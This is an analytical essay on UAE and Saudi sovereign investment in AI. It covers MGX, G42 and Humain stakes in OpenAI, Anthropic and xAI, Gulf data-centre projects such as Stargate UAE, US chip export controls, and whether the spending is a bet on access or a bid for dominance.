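# Gulf sovereign AI investment as a bet on access rather than dominance

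## The states, the funds and the question

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia are oil-exporting monarchies on the Persian Gulf, and both have become large investors in artificial intelligence. Their state-controlled funds and companies buy shares in American AI developers, build data centres at home, help pay for others in the United States, and train some of their own models. Neither state leads the field. The best-known frontier developers (companies that train the most capable models) are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, all American or American-owned. American companies also design the chips those models run on, and the US government decides which foreigners may buy them.

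A state can have ordinary reasons for spending tens of billions of dollars on a technology that others lead, such as expecting a good return or wanting an industry to support it after oil. A more ambitious explanation is that Gulf rulers expect AI to give someone an overwhelming advantage, doubt that they will be the ones to get it, and are paying early for a share. Either motive could lead to much of the same spending, so the first step in telling them apart is to identify who is spending the money.

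### Who controls the money

Abu Dhabi is the capital of the UAE and the richest of its seven emirates. It invests in AI through a handful of organisations with overlapping owners and directors. Mubadala is a sovereign wealth fund, or state-owned investment fund, that manages about $385 billion. G42 is an AI and cloud-computing company. Its cloud business, Core42, also runs data centres in the United States and is tripling its capacity there, according to the UAE Embassy in Washington. Mubadala and G42 set up MGX in March 2024 to invest in AI and semiconductors.

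The ownership of G42 is the least clear of these. Middle East AI News' *Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment a pivotal moment for G42* traces the company to 2018 and the Royal Group, the business group of Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan. Mubadala took a minority stake in 2020 in exchange for the IT company Injazat and the data-centre operator Khazna, according to Khan's *UAE's Mubadala takes stake in Abu Dhabi AI firm Group 42*. The American investment firm Silver Lake bought a stake for $800 million in 2021, and Microsoft bought one for $1.5 billion in 2024. Executives from both firms sit on G42's board. But G42 rarely discloses figures for investments in its equity, so who chairs the company is a better guide to who controls it than any list of shareholders.

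That chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon, also chairs MGX and the council that, according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office, has developed the emirate's AI policy since January 2024. Mubadala's chief executive, Khaldoon Al Mubarak, sits on G42's board and became vice chairman of MGX at its launch. Tahnoon is also deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi, national security adviser of the UAE and a brother of its president. So the official responsible for judging how advanced AI might affect the country's security also chairs the firms that invest in it. When he met a co-founder of the venture capital firm General Catalyst in October 2026, The National's *Sheikh Tahnoon holds talks with US venture capitalist David Fialkow* (2026) used his government titles in the photo caption. His overlapping roles make a strategic motive plausible but hard to prove, because he would chair MGX even if its purchases were purely commercial.

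MGX no longer spends only Abu Dhabi's money. At its launch, people familiar with the plan said its first deals would draw on new capital from the emirate's government, according to a report carried by The Edge Malaysia. Dina (2026), citing Bloomberg in *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders*, reported that by June 2026 MGX had raised close to $50 billion for a single fund from other sovereign funds, pension funds and large institutions. Pension funds invest for returns and have no interest in the UAE's place in the world, so at least some of what MGX buys has to make sense as an ordinary investment.

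In Saudi Arabia the chain is shorter. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs the Public Investment Fund (PIF), the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, which launched Humain, the national AI company, in May 2025. On 1 November 2026 PIF and Aramco, the state oil company, announced that Aramco had completed its purchase of 49% of Humain, with PIF keeping 51%. Aramco is putting in about $2.6 billion in cash during 2026, along with computing and other digital assets, according to the press release reprinted in *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection* (Abdel Azim, 2026). Since the Saudi state controls both shareholders, the sale did little to reduce its control of Humain. A public share offering might bring in outside investors. Humain is preparing for one but had not announced a date or size as of September, according to *From launch to IPO* (Arab News, 2026).

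### Chips, power, capital and Washington's say

Training a model means adjusting its internal values until its outputs improve. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion of these values. The arithmetic is simple and repetitive, and specialised chips do it in parallel. A developer needs thousands of these chips for training, then more to answer users' requests. Their processing power is called compute, and few countries have much of it. The United States and China control about 90% of the compute behind frontier systems, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026).

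The chips also need so much electricity that engineers measure the size of a data centre in watts. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Humain aims for three gigawatts of capacity by 2030, and the campus that G42 and American companies are building in Abu Dhabi is to reach five. *Navigating the AI-Energy Nexus with Geopolitical Insight* (2025) attributes the Gulf's appeal among AI companies as much to its flexibility in energy supply as to the wealth of its funds.

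The Gulf funds' wealth matters because a developer pays for chips, buildings and power before it earns anything from the model. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that keeping up with the best developers costs between 2 and 3.5 times as much each year as it did the year before, which compounds to between 8 and 43 times the starting cost over three years. Few companies can cover such a rise out of revenue, and the developers' debts are already high relative to their income. Brett McGurk, a former White House coordinator for the Middle East, said in 2025 that he did not know how anyone wins the AI race without partners who have massive capital and ready energy. McGurk was not a neutral witness, since he was by then advising Cisco, a partner in the Abu Dhabi project, but the cost estimates support his point about capital.

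Washington's power over the chips comes from its export law. American companies such as Nvidia and AMD design the leading chips, and although factories in Taiwan make most of them, US rules cover goods made abroad with American technology. A seller therefore needs an export licence or an exemption before it ships advanced chips to a buyer in the Gulf. A refusal is hard to get around because no supplier outside those rules offers equal chips in comparable numbers. The Middle East Institute says the UAE's hopes of becoming a leader in AI depend on access to American technology, especially chips. In July 2026 Washington eased the rules for the UAE in return for commitments that the Emiratis had spent years building up.

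### A decisive prize, and two ways of spending

A decisive prize is an advantage from advanced AI so large that whoever holds it can outmatch all rivals economically or militarily. The usual argument for expecting one is that AI will speed up AI research. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe the steps of this argument in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. AI systems come to match skilled people at most mental work, then help to design better AI and better chips. Each round of improvement speeds up the next, and the country that started first may pull away before the others can respond. Some analysts fear that the winner could then find and destroy a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence, so that the rival's nuclear weapons would no longer protect it.

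Many people doubt this. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could defeat such schemes even if a superintelligence devised them. Others expect spies to carry any breakthrough to rivals before it makes much difference, and sceptics of very fast growth note that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production. An advantage can also be substantial without being decisive. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) separates a race to superintelligence from the pursuit of a general technological lead, and this distinction matters for the Gulf. A profitable lead in cloud computing or chips is worth investing in, but other countries would still be powers. The ambitious reading of Gulf spending depends on what the rulers believe, whether or not they are right.

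A state that does believe in the prize can make a dominance bid, which is spending meant to make its own country or company the leader. Or it can make an access bet, which is spending meant to secure a share in, or use of, AI that others lead in building. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a qualitative model of strategic competition, draws the same distinction between nations that strive to lead and those that decline to and use their allies' AI.

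A country seeking dominance in AI buys what it needs to win by itself: frontier-scale training runs that it controls, researchers to direct them, a chip supply that no foreign government can cut off, and control of any company it invests in. A country seeking access buys minority shares and service contracts, hosts other people's machines, and builds goodwill with the likely winner's government. Some purchases could serve either aim. A large cluster of chips is an access bet if OpenAI decides what runs on it, and part of a dominance bid if G42 uses it to train a model meant to beat OpenAI's.

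Gulf states can also afford to do some of each. *Sovereign AI* (2025) describes a state's choice with a few parameters, including the weight it puts on sovereignty and the shadow price of public funds, which is what a further dollar would be worth in its next best use. Saudi Arabia and the UAE combine a high weight with a low price, and the paper argues that they move toward "managed interdependence" rather than self-sufficiency. If their shadow price is that low, how much they do of each is better evidence of which strategy they are following than an occasional home-built model.

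Official language is a poor guide to whether Gulf states seek access or dominance, because everybody claims to lead. The UAE's deputy prime minister told a summit in February 2026 that the country had become the world leader in AI adoption (Al Shouk, 2026, *The UAE is leading the way in the global AI race*), but a country can lead in adoption while using models built elsewhere. Humain's stated aim of becoming one of the world's leading exporters of AI is closer to a bid for dominance, though a company can export computing services from data centres that run on American chips. Some ambitions are regional, such as Project Transcendence, a Saudi initiative of November 2024 with a promised $100 billion, which was meant to put the kingdom ahead of its regional competitors.

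### Four kinds of access

The word "access" covers four different things, and a state can hold one without the others.

One kind of Gulf AI investment is a financial claim on a developer, such as MGX's stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. A share gives its owner a claim on the company's profits or sale value (a cash-flow right). It does not necessarily give the owner power to decide what the company does (a control right), and it does not entitle the owner to use the product.

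A country can host chips without fully controlling them. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* announced a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026, and American chips began to arrive in the country in May 2026. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* reports that G42 is piloting a system that tracks the work on its American chips and shows US partners, in real time, who is using them.

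A state can also get the right to use the best models by contract. Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, reported that OpenAI has worked with G42 on a ChatGPT for the UAE government, tuned to the local language, political outlook and limits on speech. According to Middle East AI News, business customers have been able since August 2026 to have OpenAI's models process their requests on machines inside the country. In November Abu Dhabi signed further agreements with the company, covering government services and schooling. Such contracts last only as long as the supplier's government allows. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce required Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic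 ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. MGX lost access too, although it owned part of Anthropic that month.

Political protection from the leading state is the hardest of the four to put a price on. The leader keeps supplying a partner when supplies are short, and stands by that partner if the technology makes it vulnerable to others. No fund can buy this protection outright, so the UAE works toward it by pledging investment, making security commitments and publicly choosing a side. "We are not hedging", its ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, has said of its reliance on American technology. He was speaking to people he wanted to persuade, so his statement is weak evidence of what the UAE privately expects, but it is consistent with a state giving up an alternative supplier in exchange for trust.

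### Three premises

The ambitious reading can now be put as three premises:

1. The rulers of the UAE and Saudi Arabia expect advanced AI to yield a decisive prize.
2. They expect others to win it, most likely the United States or an American company.
3. They design their spending to secure a share of what the winner gains.

Any of these claims can be false while the others are true. Buying OpenAI shares does not by itself establish a belief in a decisive prize, because an investor who only thought AI was a very good business would buy the same shares. Establishing that belief would take rulers' own words, or spending that makes poor sense if AI turns out to be merely profitable. The evidence that the two states expect others to win is how much they invest in their own models compared with other people's. That expectation would look doubtful if either state began to train models at the scale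 of the American developers. The test for design is whether the kinds of access they buy would still be worth something after somebody had won. A share of profits might not be, if the winner's government took the company over.

Gulf investment in AI can also have ordinary commercial motives that don't depend on expecting superintelligence. The oil company Aramco, for example, credits its technology programmes with $11.3 billion in value since 2023, a significant part of it from AI, and plans to use Humain's data centres and services across its industrial operations.

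## Shares in competing AI developers

Abu Dhabi owns shares in three competing American frontier developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Saudi Arabia has bought into xAI through Humain, and Qatar has bought into Anthropic. Shares are the easiest form of access to put a price on, though it is often hard to find out how much a fund paid.

### What the funds have bought

Private developers raise money in rounds, each time selling new shares to a group of investors at one price. That price multiplied by the total number of shares is the company's valuation. One or more lead investors negotiate the terms. MGX co-led OpenAI's $122 billion round, its fifth follow-on investment in that company, and joined xAI's $20 billion round, according to *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026). *Anthropic closes record $65B Series H at a $965B valuation* (2026) gives OpenAI's last reported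 valuation by June as $852 billion, but it is a page for prospective shareholders and a weaker source than the others here.

MGX bought Anthropic shares at least three times in 2026. In February it co-led a $30 billion round with four other firms, as EnterpriseAM's *MGX backs Anthropic* reported. In May Anthropic (2026) announced a further $65 billion round led by four American investment firms. The website of GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, lists MGX below them, among the "significant investors". The Qatar Investment Authority, the only known Middle Eastern backer of Anthropic before February, also added to its holding in May, according to Zawya's *Qatar's QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round*. In November MGX bought more shares in Anthropic's initial public offering, which raised gross proceeds of $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026).

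The Saudi company Humain announced that it had invested $3 billion at the start of the year in the same xAI round that MGX joined. The round closed shortly before SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, absorbed xAI in early February.

| Buyer and company | Date | Whole round | Company's valuation | Buyer's role | Buyer's own money | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MGX in xAI | By early February 2026 | $20bn | $1.25tn, merged with SpaceX | Participant | Not disclosed | Varghese |
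| Humain in xAI | By early February 2026 | $20bn | $1.25tn, merged with SpaceX | Participant | $3bn | Humain |
| MGX in Anthropic | February 2026 | $30bn | $380bn | Co-lead | Not disclosed | Varghese |
| MGX in OpenAI | 2026 | $122bn | $852bn | Co-lead | Not disclosed | Varghese |
| MGX in Anthropic | May 2026 | $65bn | $965bn | Participant | Not disclosed | GIC |
| Qatar Investment Authority in Anthropic | May 2026 | $65bn | $965bn | Participant | Not disclosed | Zawya |
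| MGX in Anthropic | November 2026 | $93.5bn (IPO) | $1.5tn at the offer price | Buyer in the offering | Not disclosed | Varghese |

Gulf investors have supplied only a small part of the rounds they joined. Shortly before the February deal, Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic's $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026) reported that MGX was in talks to provide "hundreds of millions of dollars". Anthropic went on to raise $30 billion. Although MGX co-led the round, even $1 billion from it would have been only about 3% of the total and, at a valuation of $380 billion, would have bought less than 0.3% of the company.

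Humain did publish its figure, which came to 15% of xAI's round. xAI's merger with SpaceX then turned Humain's xAI shares into SpaceX shares. EnterpriseAM, citing Bloomberg estimates, put the new holding at 0.24% of a combined company worth $1.25 trillion. That is $3 billion, about what the stake was worth before the merger. But Humain now owned a small percentage of a company that also launches rockets and runs the Starlink satellite network, rather than a stake in one that trains models. It would share the gain with SpaceX's other owners if xAI's models pulled ahead of everyone else's, and the rocket and satellite businesses would cushion its loss if the models failed.

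The UAE had more at stake in privately held AI developers than any other Gulf state, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026).

### MGX's outside investors

Abu Dhabi conceived MGX in 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release, and wants it to manage more than $100 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi's $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026). The fund MGX opened to outside investors closed with $49 billion in commitments, $4 billion above its target, and has invested in 14 companies. *Abu Dhabi's AI investment firm MGX raises $49bn for new fund* (Nagraj, 2026) reported interest from institutional and private investors in the Gulf, North America, Asia and Europe.

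In a fund of this kind, investors promise money in advance and the manager calls on it as deals come up. The manager usually charges a yearly fee and keeps part of any profit, so Abu Dhabi can earn money on shares that other people paid for. It can also offer a developer more than it could with its own money alone, which matters when the developer is choosing whom to let into a funding round.

In return, MGX gives up some freedom to overpay for shares to please a developer or the US government, because its outside investors would share the loss without getting any of the goodwill.

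### The $20 billion gain on Anthropic

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and closed that day at $97.17. An MGX spokesperson told Bloomberg that the firm's stake showed an unrealised gain of about $20 billion. MGX had not sold its shares, so the gain moves with their price. The next day the shares closed at $88.91 (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). A $20 billion gain at $97.17 implies at least 206 million shares, even if MGX had paid nothing for them, so the next day's fall reduced the value of its stake by at least $1.7 billion.

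The 2026 purchases alone do not easily account for $20 billion. *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (Scripps News, 2026) reported a valuation of $1.5 trillion at the offer price. On the same basis, the company was worth about $1.76 trillion at the first day's close, or 4.6 times its February valuation. Shares bought in February rose by less than that because Anthropic issued new shares in the meantime, so $1 billion invested then would have gained at most $3.6 billion. Shares bought in May gained at most 82%, and those bought in the IPO gained 17%.

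Unless MGX invested far more during 2026 than Bloomberg's sources expected in February, most of the gain must come from shares it bought earlier and more cheaply. Varghese reports that MGX already held a stake when it co-led the February round. A private purchase in Dubai suggests how much early shares could earn. Hussain Sajwani, chairman of the property company DAMAC, paid $50 million for Anthropic shares in 2024 and now values them at about $3 billion, according to Gulf News' *How a late-night call made Sajwani $3b on Anthropic*. At that sixtyfold return, an investment of about $340 million would have produced MGX's whole gain.

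MGX's percentage of Anthropic is also uncertain, partly because reports give different values for the company. Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, gives a lower valuation than Scripps News but a higher share price. Both valuations can be right only if they count different numbers of shares. The larger count most likely includes shares that Anthropic has promised to employees and others but not yet issued. A holding worth at least $20 billion would be at least 1.1% of Anthropic on the larger count and at least 1.5% on the smaller. Outside investors also own part of any stake MGX holds through its fund, so some of the gain may be theirs.

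### What a minority share gives its owner

MGX has mainly bought a right to share in cash flows. Fast-growing companies seldom pay dividends, so in practice an owner gets money by selling shares, which is much easier now that they trade on an exchange. This right is qualified at Anthropic, a public benefit corporation whose board must legally balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. A shareholder who thinks Anthropic is giving up profit for safety has weaker grounds for complaint than at an ordinary company.

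Gulf investors hold almost none of the control rights at Anthropic. The company has five classes of common stock and sells only one to the public (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before listing in the United States, the public's Class A shares carry one vote each. The seven co-founders together hold a single Class F share, which has no claim on profits but carries 50.1% of the general vote, enough to outvote all other voters combined.

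Anthropic's general vote elects only three of its seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects the other four, so no seat is reserved for an investor. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely and that, with the employees' support, they can overrule the trust. If all of MGX's shares carry votes, it has perhaps 1% of the general vote, and buying more shares would not let it elect a majority of the board.

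Gulf funds get no less control from their shares than other large investors do. Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4%, but both hold Class N shares, which have no vote on general matters. MGX, by contrast, bought voting shares in Anthropic's public offering. Humain's stake in SpaceX gives it little power because the company gave Musk shares with extra votes before listing in June 2026. Varghese describes MGX's role in the OpenAI and xAI funding rounds without mentioning a board seat or any voting agreement.

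Large investors in private companies often negotiate a right to see the accounts. At a meeting in October 2026, MGX's directors noted strong revenue growth at Anthropic and OpenAI, neither of which had yet listed. The directors may have seen private reports, but revenue figures for both companies were also reaching the public, so the remark is weak evidence that they had. A developer has good reason to keep its technical plans from a shareholder that owns part of its rivals. Now that Anthropic is listed, MGX can read the same financial filings as anyone else.

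Shares carry no right to use a company's models, so an investor who wants that right needs a separate contract. Anthropic's suppliers, several of which also own shares, have agreements that cover when the company can draw on their financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent. Humain also has a separate partnership with xAI to build 500 megawatts of computing capacity in Saudi Arabia, alongside plans to deploy xAI's chatbot, Grok, in the kingdom. MGX is helping to develop a computing campus in France, but the French developer Mistral, rather than MGX, will get priority access to it.

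An investor without votes can still have influence if the company expects to need its money again. MGX may have gained this kind of influence at OpenAI by investing repeatedly, though that is hard to observe from outside. Investors probably have less of this leverage at Anthropic than they used to. By Mowshowitz's reading, the company had $131 billion on hand before it listed, and Zinner reports that it expects to net about $117 billion from the IPO and a concurrent private sale. It has roughly $900 billion in long-term commitments, nearly all for computing, of which about $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. Anthropic can do without any single investor for now, but it may need to return to investors later to meet those commitments.

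### Why own three rivals

Investors in young technology companies often avoid backing direct competitors, and EnterpriseAM observed that people tend to see support for one AI developer as taking sides. MGX has backed three competing developers. Suppose a fund has $3 billion to invest in three developers that are equally likely to win, and the winner's shares will rise tenfold while the others' become worthless. If the fund puts everything into one company, it has a one-in-three chance of $30 billion and a two-in-three chance of nothing. If it puts $1 billion into each, it ends up with $10 billion whoever wins, as long as the winner still honours its shareholders' claims. The average result is $10 billion in both cases, but spreading the money removes the risk of picking the wrong company.

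The developers' own plans make that risk serious. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a bet on "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and as an admission that the business will lose to its rivals if that bet fails. An investor who owned only Anthropic would bear all of that risk, while MGX would recover some of the loss if OpenAI or xAI closed the loop first.

MGX gives up very little influence over each company by spreading its money, so the usual argument for concentrating it barely applies. Even if MGX had put everything into Anthropic and held several times its present stake, it would still have fewer shares than Amazon, which has no general vote, and it could not outvote the founders.

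The portfolio still has gaps. MGX's stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would gain little if the most successful models came from Google DeepMind, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. MGX has invested twice in Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that grew out of DeepMind, but this gives it no stake in DeepMind's Gemini models. All three holdings would also fall together if customers wanted less AI than investors expect. MGX has invested in other parts of the industry, including the data-software company Databricks, but those businesses depend on much the same demand.

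### The dispute over Gulf money in Anthropic

Anthropic has found Gulf investors harder to justify than its rivals have, because it has argued in public that democracies should lead in AI. The issue came up in early 2024 through the bankruptcy of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that had invested in Anthropic in 2021. FTX's estate sold a stake of roughly 8% for a reported $884 million, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, which valued Anthropic at about $11 billion. Rooney (2024) reported in *Anthropic Is Lining up a New Slate of Investors* that Saudi money was unwelcome. Anthropic did not treat every Gulf buyer alike, since Sajwani's $50 million purchase was part of the FTX sale.

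By July 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told staff in an internal message that the company would seek state investment from the UAE and Qatar, and he accepted that this would "enrich dictators". He wrote that he was "not thrilled" about it, but that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. The Decoder's *Anthropic's CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* compared the message with his earlier argument that democracies must set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world.

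WIRED, which had obtained the message, also printed a response from Anthropic spokesperson Christopher Nulty in *Leaked Memo: Anthropic CEO Says the Company Will Pursue Gulf State Investments* (2025). He said the company had always wanted the supply chain for frontier models to be on American soil, and that it believed in sharing the benefits of AI. OpenAI had by then gone further, taking MGX's backing for Stargate, its American data-centre project, and announcing a data centre in Abu Dhabi. Anthropic was in effect treating Gulf investment separately from hosting chips in the Gulf, which has some logic because a state could seize chips on its territory, but a shareholder with 1% of the votes could not.

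The criticism returned in June 2026, nine days after the $65 billion round, when Biddle (2026) accused Anthropic of a double standard in *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, an article for The Intercept. In May, Anthropic had published a policy paper arguing that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of authoritarian governments such as China's. Biddle pointed out that the paper left out Abu Dhabi, a part-owner of Anthropic that he called a repressive dictatorship.

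Nulty's statement from the year before answers only part of this charge. It explains why Anthropic would keep its training in the United States, but not why the company would treat one authoritarian government as a threat and accept another as an owner. The company could reply that owning a small share of profits is very different from leading in AI, and its voting rules support that reply. But those rules don't address Amodei's own worry that Anthropic's success would make such rulers richer, and MGX's $20 billion gain suggests that it has.

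Amodei argued that a business could not easily be so selective, but that defence is less convincing after the IPO. Alongside the public offering, Anthropic sold $26 billion of shares privately to seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. No Gulf fund was part of the private sale, and MGX bought its new shares in the public offering. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO*, reported that the listing came as a UAE delegation was seeking closer ties with American companies.

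## Data centres on Gulf soil

Hosting data centres puts the machines on a state's territory, whereas shares in OpenAI give a fund a financial claim. The largest data centre site in the Gulf is the campus under construction in Abu Dhabi, and Saudi Arabia is building others through Humain.

### Who does what at a hosted site

One company rarely supplies everything a data centre needs. The host country usually provides the land and the power connection. A developer constructs the building, with its cooling and backup power. Somebody buys the chips, normally the most expensive item, and an operator installs and runs them. An AI company or cloud provider then pays for computing time, which it uses itself or resells.

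A data-centre host that only leases out the building collects rent, and the tenant bears the risk that newer chips will make the installed ones obsolete. If the host also owns the chips, it can charge for computing, which earns more while demand is strong, but it then bears that risk.

The UAE and the United States agreed the terms for the UAE–US AI Campus during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42 is building the campus on a 10-square-mile site and will operate it with several American companies. Nuclear, solar and gas plants are to supply the power. The two governments agreed to reserve the computing capacity for approved cloud providers and US hyperscalers, which are companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google that run the largest cloud services.

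Stargate UAE, the one-gigawatt cluster for OpenAI, is the first part of the campus. Khazna, G42's data-centre company, is constructing the buildings, and OpenAI and Oracle will operate the cluster, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*. OpenAI and G42 announced the project without naming the owner of the chips. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, an entry in its directory of data centres, lists G42 as the likely owner and OpenAI as the user. If so, the Emirati company is paying for the chips, the most expensive part of the project, and OpenAI will decide how to use them.

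In return, G42 gets a large tenant, and the UAE gets computing close to its users. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said that the finished cluster could connect every government agency and commercial institution in the country to the most advanced models. But they would use those models as OpenAI's customers, with no right to direct the cluster. The UAE also agreed to invest in OpenAI's data centres in the United States. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, promised in a G42 statement (2025) to keep matching there whatever the company builds in the UAE.

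Xiao also hopes to sell AI services abroad, but EconoTimes found no revenue forecast or named overseas customer. One idea is the "digital embassy", which would store a foreign government's data in the UAE to protect it from natural disasters and cybercrime. G42 was preparing to offer this to governments in 2025, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 eyes chip options beyond Nvidia* (2025).

The campus's main stated purpose is to answer requests from users in the region. Distance delays each answer, which matters to users waiting for a reply but hardly affects a training run that lasts weeks. The Commerce Department estimated that nearly half the world's population lives within 2,000 miles of the UAE, while Semafor put the number at 2.9 billion, or about a third. Either figure would justify a large regional data centre. A site built to serve users fits a bet on access better than a bid for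 dominance, though OpenAI could also train models on the same chips.

Hosting also uses electricity that the country could sell or use in other ways. At full capacity the campus could draw power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). Most of the campus still needed tenants when Semafor reported on the leasing talks in September 2025. OpenAI had committed to one of the campus's five gigawatts. Google and Microsoft were the furthest along in negotiations for some of the rest, and Amazon, Meta and xAI were also in talks, but none had signed.

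### The first 200 megawatts

Companies announce data centres years before they finish them, and often before they have the money. Announced capacity is therefore much weaker evidence than financed capacity, and only running capacity gives anyone access to computing.

The nearest milestone for Stargate UAE is the first 200 megawatts. In December 2025, Mubadala's Khaldoon Al Mubarak promised them for the third quarter of 2026 and said that more than 5,000 people were working on the site (The National, 2025). By June 2026, the expected date had moved to some time before the end of the year (TradeArabia, *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi*, 2026). Khazna told The Washington Post for *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war* that it still expected to deliver in the fourth quarter. A delay of about three months is small for a project of this size, especially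 with a war in the region.

Epoch AI's entry, updated on 18 November 2026, listed the site as under construction with no capacity running. Its newest satellite image was a year old and showed two partly built halls, so its figure of zero capacity is a judgement. Epoch AI expected both halls to be running by December, based partly on a similar Khazna data centre in Ajman, another emirate. That data centre was more than a year late.

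The remaining 800 megawatts are further off. Epoch AI's median estimate for the full gigawatt is January 2028, which assumes eight more halls of 100 megawatts each, none of which had visibly been started by November 2025. It estimates the capital cost at $7.6 billion for the first 200 megawatts and $37.9 billion for the whole gigawatt, about a quarter more than the $30 billion reported in The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

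It is harder to find out how much of that money is in place. Two Abu Dhabi banks have lent Khazna $2.62 billion for data centres in Abu Dhabi, Dubai and Ajman, according to MEED's *UAE’s Khazna acquires land for 200MW Dammam data centre*. MEED describes Stargate UAE separately from those projects, so the loan may not cover it. Even if the whole loan went to Stargate UAE, it would pay for only about a third of the first phase.

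OpenAI has cut back its plans for Stargate sites in other countries. The Abu Dhabi campus has stopped using the Stargate name for its first phase, according to a Bloomberg article carried by the Saudi business newspaper الاقتصادية in *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). However, OpenAI's November agreements in Abu Dhabi suggest that it is still interested in the emirate. They covered energy, investment and public services, and funds in the region were reportedly discussing taking part in an OpenAI financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion, according to Lee (2026) in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*.

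### Humain's sites in Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia had 467 megawatts of data-centre capacity in the first quarter of 2026, up from 68 in 2021, according to official figures quoted in *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (Hancock, 2026). That total covers every data centre in the kingdom, regardless of owner or use. Humain alone plans to have 1.9 gigawatts by 2030, about four times that total, and more than 6 gigawatts by 2034.

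Reports differ on the 2030 target. *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (Arab News, 2026), published two months after Hancock's article, gives three gigawatts. Humain may have raised its goal, or the two figures may measure different things, since Hancock refers to computing capacity and Arab News to data-centre capacity. Data-centre capacity includes power for cooling and other equipment, so it is normally higher, though rarely by more than half.

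Humain's actual deals are much smaller. In October 2026 it agreed to a plan with Nvidia for 84 megawatts of computing, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). About 60% of that capacity, 50 megawatts, is for an American customer that Humain did not name, which leaves 34 megawatts for Humain or other customers. The planned 500-megawatt site with xAI is bigger, and Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, has said the company has secured more than 200 plots of land, according to DIGITIMES.

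In November, Humain signed loan agreements worth $667 million with the state's National Infrastructure Fund to pay for AI chips, substations and grid connections. These were the first loans under a January framework that offers up to $1.2 billion towards 250 megawatts. Because Humain is borrowing to buy chips, it will probably own at least some of the chips its customers use, much as G42 seems to in Abu Dhabi.

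Epoch AI's cost estimate for Stargate UAE works out at about $38 million per megawatt. At that rate, 250 megawatts would cost roughly $9.5 billion, and the whole framework would cover about an eighth of it. Humain would need to find most of the money elsewhere unless it builds more cheaply or its customers bring their own chips.

Other companies are building in the kingdom. Amazon plans to provide up to 50 megawatts in a Saudi "AI Zone" by 2028, and Microsoft said in September that its Saudi data centres would open to customers in November 2026. Khazna, an Abu Dhabi company, has bought land in Dammam for a site of up to 200 megawatts, so it may compete with Humain for tenants in Humain's home market.

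### How much computing this is

Engineers compare chips of different generations by converting them to H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022. Epoch AI estimates that the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE will hold the equivalent of 253,000 H100s, or about 0.8 kilowatts each. The site will have fewer physical chips than that, because each newer chip is equivalent to several H100s. At the same power per H100-equivalent, Humain's 84 megawatts would hold about 105,000 H100-equivalents, its 1.9 gigawatts about 2.4 million, and the full Abu Dhabi campus about 6.3 million. Sites that open later should need less power per H100-equivalent, since chips keep getting more efficient. Epoch AI's projection for the full gigawatt of Stargate UAE works out at half a kilowatt each.

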